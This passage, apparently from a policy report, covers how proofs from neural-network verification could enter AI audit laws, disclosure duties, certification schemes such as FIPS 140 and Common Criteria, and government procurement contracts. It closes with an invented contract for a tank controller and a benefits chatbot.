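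The definition of an audit also changed. In one draft, an audit assessed whether a system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final version, it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A solver's result is evidence about the system, so it would have fitted the draft definition. Under the final definition, an auditor would more likely examine whether the company runs its solver as its procedures require.

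AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct these audits in California. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must register a standard procedure that names the standards it applies, including any from the International Organization for Standardization. The auditor must also explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The procedure could cite ISO/IEC 24029-2, the standard on formal methods for neural networks. An auditor that relied on a solver could support its accuracy claim with the solver's results on networks with planted counterexamples.

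The auditor's report must include documentation that shows the basis for the results and disclose any gaps in access. If the auditor could not see the weights or rerun the queries, the report would have to mention it. The report goes to the audited company, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor keeps the supporting documents for ten years.

An auditor also may not evaluate work that it materially designed or developed for the company, so a specialist who wrote a company's properties or set up its solver could not later audit the result. Few people are experts in neural network verification, so this rule might make it harder to find a qualified auditor.

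The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative argued that a registry without objective standards would lead to audits of inconsistent quality. The final text requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which partly supports the Chamber's objection. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards future audit requirements.

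### How a solver's result could enter

The safety framework is the most direct way to bring proofs about neural networks under these laws, because a developer can use it to make binding commitments. Suppose a company puts a small classifier in front of its language model to block requests about nerve agents. It could promise in its framework to release the system only if a solver proves, for at least 90% of a random sample of such requests, that small changes to the numbers representing the words do not turn "block" into "allow". In Illinois, an auditor would then check whether the company had kept its promise, and the company could be fined up to $1 million if it had not.

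This makes a promise meaningful, but it also discourages companies from making one, because a framework that does not mention solvers is equally lawful and a vague commitment is easier to keep. The laws do require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and accepted best practice. A company could cite ISO/IEC 24029-2, though the clause does not require it to adopt any particular standard. If formal checks of small safety components became common practice, a company that omitted them would find the omission harder to justify.

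Developers could also include a solver's result in the report on each new model. Large developers must use this report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Illinois also requires these summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software can read a field that gives a risk as "low", but it cannot check whether the entry is right. Kekatos and colleagues count a method as formal only if it produces something that an independent tool could check. To meet that standard, a machine-readable summary would need to include or refer to a property file, a counterexample or a proof certificate.

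Illinois prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A company might violate this rule by describing a sampled result as a proof that its nerve-agent filter worked. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that relied on a respected solver with an undiscovered bug would probably be exempt. Documenting the solver's version, the settings and an independent check would help the company show that its reliance was reasonable.

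### Voluntary promises in September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, and the companies will police themselves, the Associated Press reported. Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to accepting outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could get more direct access to the weights than most auditors, but their agreement with each company will determine what they may run and what they may publish.

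### What companies have disclosed so far

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on what they disclose about their main models. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover the training data and computation, the model itself, and its use after release. In the third edition, from December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen to 40, from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training computation and how people use the models.

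Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the new edition revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Scores still ranged from 14 to 95, which shows that most companies could disclose far more than they do. The index measures how much companies disclose, not how strong their evidence is, so a company could gain points by fully describing a weak test.

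Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Illinois accepts a system card as the required report. These cards usually contain benchmark scores, the results of testers' attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and findings by outside evaluators. All of this evidence comes from tests, so a developer that called a result "formally verified" in a card would need to add the seven items listed in the first section.

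New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law requires companies to post the results of an audit. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a rule that employers who use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent bias audit every year and post a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

```
impact ratio  =  selection rate of a group / highest selection rate of any group

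men:     40 of 100 selected
women:   30 of 100 selected
impact ratio for women  =  0.30 / 0.40  =  0.75
```

The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply by posting a poor result. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants.

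The study does not establish that the other 373 employers broke the law. The rule applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report means a violation, a lawful exemption or no tool at all. Employers also have a reason to interpret the definition narrowly, because posting a low ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit.

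Weak enforcement added to the problem. The city department responsible for the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit of the department published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The frontier laws leave less room for this kind of doubt because a company's revenue and training computation are measurable, although outsiders may not know how much computation it used. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the yearly disclosure statement it requires from 2027. But the duty to publish a proof would have the same weakness as Local Law 144 if it applied only to systems that companies considered suitable for formal verification. A company whose solver runs had gone badly could decide that its network was unsuitable and post nothing.

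### Objections to compelled disclosure

Companies object that disclosure can destroy trade secrets, and American courts have sometimes agreed. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned health and safety data that a pesticide maker had submitted to the government. The Supreme Court held that disclosing data submitted while the statute guaranteed secrecy could be a taking of property for which the government owed compensation. It found no taking for data submitted after Congress changed the statute to permit disclosure, because the company knew the conditions when it applied for approval. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

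These cases suggest that a disclosure law is safer if it states in advance which documents will become public. They also favour disclosing results rather than weights. A company can usually publish a property, an input range and the number of failed queries without revealing how to copy its network. Proof certificates can reveal the weights, so a law that required companies to publish them would face a stronger objection. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove part of the conflict between disclosure and secrecy, but only for networks small enough for such proofs to be feasible.

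The First Amendment limits what a government can force a company to say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states may generally require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their commercial speech, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. But in 2024, the federal appeals court for California held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that social media companies would probably succeed in challenging a requirement to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The court reached a similar conclusion that year in *NetChoice v. Bonta* about a requirement to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful content.

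In both cases, the state wanted companies to express views on contested questions. A solver's result is easier to defend as a factual statement because it shows whether a network satisfies a precise condition. A law requiring a company to state whether its product is "safe" would be harder to defend. The frontier laws fall in between, since a catastrophic risk assessment combines test results with judgements about what might happen. These laws also let developers choose their own methods, which may make the duty less intrusive but makes the reports harder to compare.

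Publishing a counterexample before the company has fixed the network could help an attacker, whether the network is small or large. If a solver finds a sensor reading that makes a collision-avoidance system choose the wrong turn, nobody should publish that reading while aircraft still use the network. But the company can immediately disclose that a counterexample exists, give the full input to the authority, and publish it after updating the network. Illinois's redaction rules would allow this kind of delay for documents published under the state's act.

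Critics also fear that disclosure laws encourage box-ticking. The experience with Local Law 144 supports this concern, as does the focus on internal processes in the Illinois and California laws. A company could pass an audit by following a poor procedure exactly. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who spoke in favour of AB 1405, compared AI audits to audits of financial statements, which businesses need in order to function. The comparison is imperfect because AI auditors have no agreed definition of an acceptable model, whereas financial auditors can rely on detailed accounting rules. For a narrow property, a solver can partly fill this gap because a second party can repeat the query and get a definite answer, but somebody still has to decide whether the property is worth proving.

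### Publication, confidential submission or a summary

The laws combine three ways of disclosing evidence, and each lets outsiders check different things.

| | Full publication | Confidential submission | Published summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a counterexample | Anyone with access to the network | The authority, if it has such access | Nobody |
| Checking a certificate | Anyone | The authority or its expert, if they get the weights | Nobody |
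| Noticing omitted failures | Possible with a complete log | Possible with a complete log | Possible only if the summary gives totals |
| Main danger for the company | Copying and attacks | A leak | An unfavourable comparison with competitors |

Publishing the blood-test software described earlier in full, along with its solver results for 1,000 patient records, would let any researcher repeat the work, but it would reveal the network and the patients' data. A confidential submission would protect both, but it would help only if the authority had someone who could run a checker. In Illinois, the reports go to an emergency management agency, which may not have such staff.

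A summary burdens the company least and reaches the most people, but it can mislead if it reports only the successes, like the selective certificates described earlier. A law could require it to state the total number of queries, how they were chosen and the number of each kind of answer, none of which would reveal a trade secret. Even a complete summary does not let readers confirm the figures.

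A company can also link a published summary to the evidence it keeps confidential. It publishes the totals with a cryptographic commitment to the network, the full log and the certificates, and keeps the files themselves. If a patient is harmed two years later, a court or regulator can demand the files and compare them with the commitment. If the company had replaced an embarrassing log, the files would not match. This works only if the files still exist. Illinois requires developers to keep redacted information for five years, but a medical device or an aircraft component can stay in use for much longer.

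## Procurement rules and contracts

A buyer can ask for evidence that no statute requires, because a supplier who refuses can lose the sale. The buyer can write the safety property into the contract, name the checker, and withhold payment until the checker accepts the certificate. If the network comes inside equipment, the buyer also receives the weights in some form, which many regulators never receive.

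How much a supplier will agree to depends partly on the size of the order. If the evidence costs $200,000 to produce and check, it adds $20 to the price of each controller in an order of 10,000, but $10,000 to each in an order of 20. The supplier may prefer to lose the smaller order. A government-wide purchasing rule solves this by combining the demand of many agencies.

Buyers have less power when only two or three companies make what they need, since refusing to buy may hurt them more than the supplier. Urgency also weakens buyers, because a hospital that needs ventilators this week will not wait for a solver to finish. A buyer without technical staff may accept a worthless property, such as robustness within a radius so small that it contains no other image the file format can store. Public buyers must also keep the competition open. An agency that required a certificate only one company's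 solver can produce would risk a legal challenge from the other bidders.

### Validated cryptography under FIPS 140

Since 1995, the US government has used its buying power to require validation of cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data and manage keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation scheme with Canada's cybersecurity agency, using a standard called FIPS 140. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a federal agency that needs encryption must use a validated module, and data encrypted by any other module count as unprotected.

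The vendor hires an independent, accredited laboratory, which tests the module against a fixed list of requirements at one of four security levels. The laboratory sends its evidence to the government programme, whose staff review it and ask questions. If they are satisfied, they publish a certificate and a description of the module, called its security policy. A full validation normally stays active for five years. More than 1,000 modules have active validations, and the programme has validated over 5,000 since it began.

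FIPS 140 relies on tests and documents, not formal proofs, but a similar scheme could work for solver results. FIPS 140 separates the company that makes the claim, the laboratory that tests it and the authority that accepts it, and a buyer only has to look up a certificate. NIST's public *Modules In Process List* names most of the modules under review and shows whether the laboratory or the government has to act next.

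NIST charges between $16,000 and $19,000 in 2026 to review a full submission for the certificate, depending on the security level, up from between $10,000 and $14,000 in 2023. Laboratories charge separate fees. *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, a market analysis by ABI Research, estimates that the total cost can easily exceed $200,000 and that the process takes 18 to 30 months.

Delay is the most common complaint. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that testing and validation have taken up to two years, while software vendors now release new versions within weeks or months. It attributes the delays to staff shortages, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents, and notes that they leave agencies with fewer products to choose from. By February 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS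 140-3, the newest version of the standard, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*.

NIST responded with interim validations that last two years, and it reports that these greatly sped up processing. But Lawlor (2025), from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, reported that they had not significantly shortened the timelines, and estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one Intel module spent at least 341 days on the public list, 250 of them waiting for its review to begin.

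The size of the list gives some support to both views. It grew from 236 entries in September 2025 to 244 in late July 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). By 30 November 2026 it had fallen to 181. Of the 172 entries that NIST displayed by name on that date, only 13 were still waiting for a review to start.

NIST advises organisations to install security patches promptly, but a patch can invalidate a cryptographic module's validation by changing the module or its operating environment. An agency may then have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired module without a valid certificate. Customers of a company that retrained its neural network every month would face the same choice.

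NIST is addressing both problems through automation. In the system that Celi and colleagues describe, laboratories submit evidence in a structured format, and software immediately flags anything missing. A human reviewer still has to confirm that the submission makes sense, for example that the laboratory has not submitted a network switch as a software module. The project covers first submissions and leaves those that only fix a vulnerability to later phases. Software could handle more of the review for neural networks, because a checker can confirm the proof as well as the completeness of the file.

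A certified product can still be ineligible for purchase. In a 2018 notice reproduced in NIST's *Archived Notices*, the programme warned vendors that a separate law bars agencies from doing business with certain companies, whatever validations their products hold. Certificates also expire with the standard behind them. After 21 September 2026, agencies could use modules validated under the older FIPS 140-2 only in existing systems. A purchasing rule for neural networks would need a similar provision in case someone finds a serious bug in an approved checker.

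### Formal models under Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, are more relevant here because their top levels require formal methods. A developer states the product's security objectives in a document called the security target. A licensed laboratory then examines the product and the developer's evidence, and a national authority issues a certificate and publishes a report. Buyers, including governments, can require a certificate at one of seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7.

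Only the upper levels involve formal or semi-formal descriptions. Heiser (2021), in the lecture *Verification and seL4*, summarised what each level demands:

| What the developer describes | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Not evaluated | Not evaluated | Formal | Formal |
| Specification | Informal | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Formal |
| Design | Informal | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Formal |
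| Implementation | Not evaluated | Informal | Informal | Informal |

ISO/IEC call EAL7, the highest evaluation assurance level, "formally verified design and tested". The proof covers the design, but the link between the design and the actual code can remain informal. For neural networks, a solver's result applies directly to the weights, but there is often no good specification to prove.

To meet the formal requirement, the developer expresses the security objectives as mathematical properties, builds a formal model of the product's security functions and proves that the model has those properties. The laboratory reads the model and the proof. Someone still has to judge informally whether the model describes the product and whether the properties express the objectives.

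The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2022) points out a gap in this procedure. Version 2.3 of the criteria required the model to cover at least access control and information flow, if the state of the art permitted. Version 3.1 lets developers choose which policies to model and gives the laboratory no criterion for objecting. A developer could therefore prove an easy property and leave the difficult ones out of the model, and the laboratory would have to judge only what the model included. A contract for a neural network would have the same gap if it required "a formally verified property" without naming the property.

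High assurance levels are also expensive. EURO-MILS's *Technical Analysis of Available Assurance Techniques* describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product. In one US project built to the top rating of an older American scheme, formal work added about 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software. It uncovered 68% of the flaws the team found in the most critical mechanisms. In a later project, formal methods could have detected only 14% of all the flaws found. The benefit of formal work depends on how many of the possible flaws the model covers.

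Supporters reply that better engineering reduces the cost. The US National Security Agency commissioned a small access-control system to test this claim, and its developers reported that they had met the requirements of EAL5 economically and argued that EAL7 was within reach. The developers had an interest in this conclusion. Their system was also new, so the result does not contradict the view that adding such evidence to an existing product is uneconomical. The difference between new and existing products probably matters for neural networks too, since a company that plans for verification can choose a small network with ReLUs, while a company with a finished product has to verify the network it already has.

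### What public buyers of AI can request

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office numbered M-25-22, sets out the main current rules on how US civilian agencies buy AI. It replaced an earlier memorandum on the same subject. It applies to contracts that result from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewals of older contracts from that date.

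The memorandum encourages agencies to obtain documentation that makes a system's workings clearer and lets them track its performance. Where practicable, they should ask for detailed demonstrations and tests in realistic conditions. It also strongly encourages them to state their requirements as measurable results, so that they can assess a vendor's claims before signing and monitor the system afterwards. These passages do not mention formal proof, but an agency could state a property as one of its measurable results. Vought also tells agencies to ensure that the components needed to operate and monitor a system stay available for as long as necessary. An agency could use this to require the vendor to keep the property files, the certificates and a working copy of the checker.

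A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to stop or pause any "high-impact" AI system that does not meet the minimum requirements, and to publish any waivers with a justification, the National Law Review reports. AI is high-impact when its output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, health or access to benefits. The public would therefore see a waiver granted for missing evidence, but might not see the evidence itself.

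M-25-22 does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system. It also exempts common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors, and AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work. A neural network inside an ordinary purchased device could fall under the exemption for commercial products, even though solvers can handle many such networks.

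Defence buyers work under separate rules. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing, and for further testing when a system changes, but it does not require formal proof. Acquisition rules govern access to the weights, and under them the government's rights in software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the department funded a network, it is in a strong position to obtain the weights and give them to a laboratory. If it buys a commercial product, it normally gets the same licence as other customers and has to negotiate for anything more.

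Public buyers in the EU can use the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* as a template, which has a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other systems and a commentary. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the clauses as non-binding. A disclaimer in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) states that they do not reflect the Commission's official position and that buyers use them at their own risk.

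The full version follows the AI Act, so it gives a buyer a contractual basis for requesting the kinds of evidence the Act requires, such as technical documentation and information about robustness. The Act does not mention formal proof, so a buyer who wants one has to add that requirement to the contract. A city that buys software today can immediately request the documents the Act requires, even though the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027 or later.

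Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the 2025 update as minor and complains that the commentary gives little guidance on putting the clauses into practice or fitting them into the rest of a contract. Most of the difficulty with formal evidence lies in these practical details, because a clause that requires an "appropriate" level of robustness repeats the vagueness of Article 15, and the parties still have to agree on a radius, an input set and a pass mark.

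### Paying for the methods

A buyer cannot usefully demand evidence that nobody knows how to produce, but a government can pay researchers to develop a way to produce it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, did this through its Assured Autonomy programme. DARPA (2017) announced that the programme would develop tools to provide evidence that a learning system meets explicitly stated safety goals.

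A DARPA briefing for potential bidders illustrated the need with two braking systems. Engineers can assure the safety of an electronic brake that a driver operates, but they could not do so for one that a neural network applies after recognising an obstacle. The briefing described an assurance case as a chain of reasoning from evidence to a safety claim, and a learning component breaks that chain. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, existing methods also assumed that a system stops learning once it is in use, so the programme aimed for assurance that continues during operation. In January 2020, DARPA (2020) reported that formal safety assurances for such systems still lagged behind the technology.

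According to *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, the programme's teams developed an architecture and a set of tools for building assurance cases. They released these on a platform for researchers and planned to release them on one run by the Defense Department. The programme also produced workshops, publications and a neural network verification competition, presumably VNN-COMP. These results help companies produce evidence, but none is a safety case that a military buyer accepted for a product.

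A later DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, funds a different approach. The programme's teams combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program works with explicit rules, according to CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre. Engineers may be able to prove more about a system with established methods if more of its behaviour follows from explicit rules.

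### An illustrative contract

The contract terms below are invented examples for two products. The first is the water-tank controller described earlier, a network with one ReLU that a water utility buys with its pumps. The second is a chatbot that a benefits agency rents as an online service and that must never reveal one claimant's data to another.

| Term | Tank controller | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
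| Network's hash | Hash of the file in the controller, which an inspector can read | The file is on the supplier's servers |
| Property | After one minute, the level is between 4 and 6 metres | No formula for "another claimant's data" |
| Input set | Level from 4 to 6 metres, users draw off 0 to 1 metre a minute | Every possible conversation |
| Certificate format | Alethe, without holes | None exists for this claim |
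| Checker | Carcara, in a version named in the contract | None exists for this claim |
| Who runs it | A laboratory that the utility chooses and pays | A laboratory, if the supplier grants access |
| Re-verification | Before the utility loads any new file | The supplier can change the model at any time |
| Remedy | Repair within 30 days, or a refund | The parties cannot say what counts as a failed proof |

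For the controller, a short calculation shows how the terms work together. If h is the water level and w is the amount that users draw off in a minute, the next level is 3 + 0.5h − w, and the certificate comes down to two equations:

```
next level - 4  =  0.5*(h - 4) + (1 - w)
6 - next level  =  0.5*(6 - h) + w
```

On the agreed input set, no term on the right-hand side can be negative, so the next level lies between 4 and 6. The laboratory confirms this and checks the hash against the file in the controller, and then the utility pays.

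A year later, the supplier offers the quantised version described earlier, which stores weights in steps of 0.07 and so turns 0.5 into 0.49. The re-verification term now applies. The first equation becomes

```
next level - 4  =  0.51*(h - 4) + (1 - w) - 0.02
```

The leftover −0.02 prevents the proof, and a solver finds that the level can fall to 3.98 metres. The utility refuses the update. The supplier then rounds the weight up to 0.56 instead of down, and the equations become

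```
next level - 4  =  0.44*(h - 4) + (1 - w) + 0.12
6 - next level  =  0.44*(6 - h) + w
```

The property holds again, and the level now stays at least 12 centimetres above the lower limit. The repair costs the supplier almost nothing, but without the contract term, perhaps nobody would have looked for the fault.

The input set also divides responsibility between the parties. If firefighters draw 2 metres in a minute and the level falls below 4 metres, the supplier has not broken the contract. The utility should therefore base the demand limit on its own records, with a margin for emergencies, and the contract should state who bears the loss when demand exceeds that limit.

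The contract should state in advance that a timeout or a certificate with a gap counts as no proof, whatever the solver reported. If the solver settles a query without writing a certificate, as PICID sometimes does, the contract could accept a proof from a second solver. A counterexample that works on the delivered controller should trigger the remedy even if every earlier check succeeded. Either party can replay it in seconds, so there is little to dispute in court.

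The chatbot has no formula to serve as the second term. The agency could substitute a measurable rule, for example that no reply may contain a nine-digit social security number. But the model could follow that rule and still write the digits as words, or reveal a claimant's illness without using any number. Even with a perfect formula, the input set would be too large, because a model that distinguishes 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. BEAVER can bound the probability of a bad reply, but only for one prompt at a time, which is far short of the promise the agency wants.

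The remaining terms then lose most of their effect. A hash holds the supplier to one model only if the agency can confirm which model is answering its queries, which would take a secure enclave or something similar. The supplier might agree to announce updates, but there would be no proof to repeat after each one, and a remedy for a failed proof would never apply. The agency could still demand compensation for an actual leak, but that is an ordinary warranty and does not show in advance whether the system is safe.

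The agency can recover part of the guarantee by relying on ordinary software instead of the language model to restrict access. The contract could require the software around the chatbot to fetch only the records of the person who has logged in, and engineers can prove that it does. The model then cannot leak another claimant's file from the database, because it never receives the file. It might still repeat data it memorised in training. M-25-22 reduces this risk by requiring contracts to forbid suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent.

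For everything else, such as wrong advice about eligibility, the agency has to rely on tests. If a laboratory draws 3,000 conversations at random from real use and finds no serious error, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1% for conversations of that kind. The contract can set that figure as a pass mark, require a new sample after every update and reduce the fee when the chatbot fails. The contract should call the result an estimate, because a random sample of conversations does not represent claimants who try to trick the chatbot.
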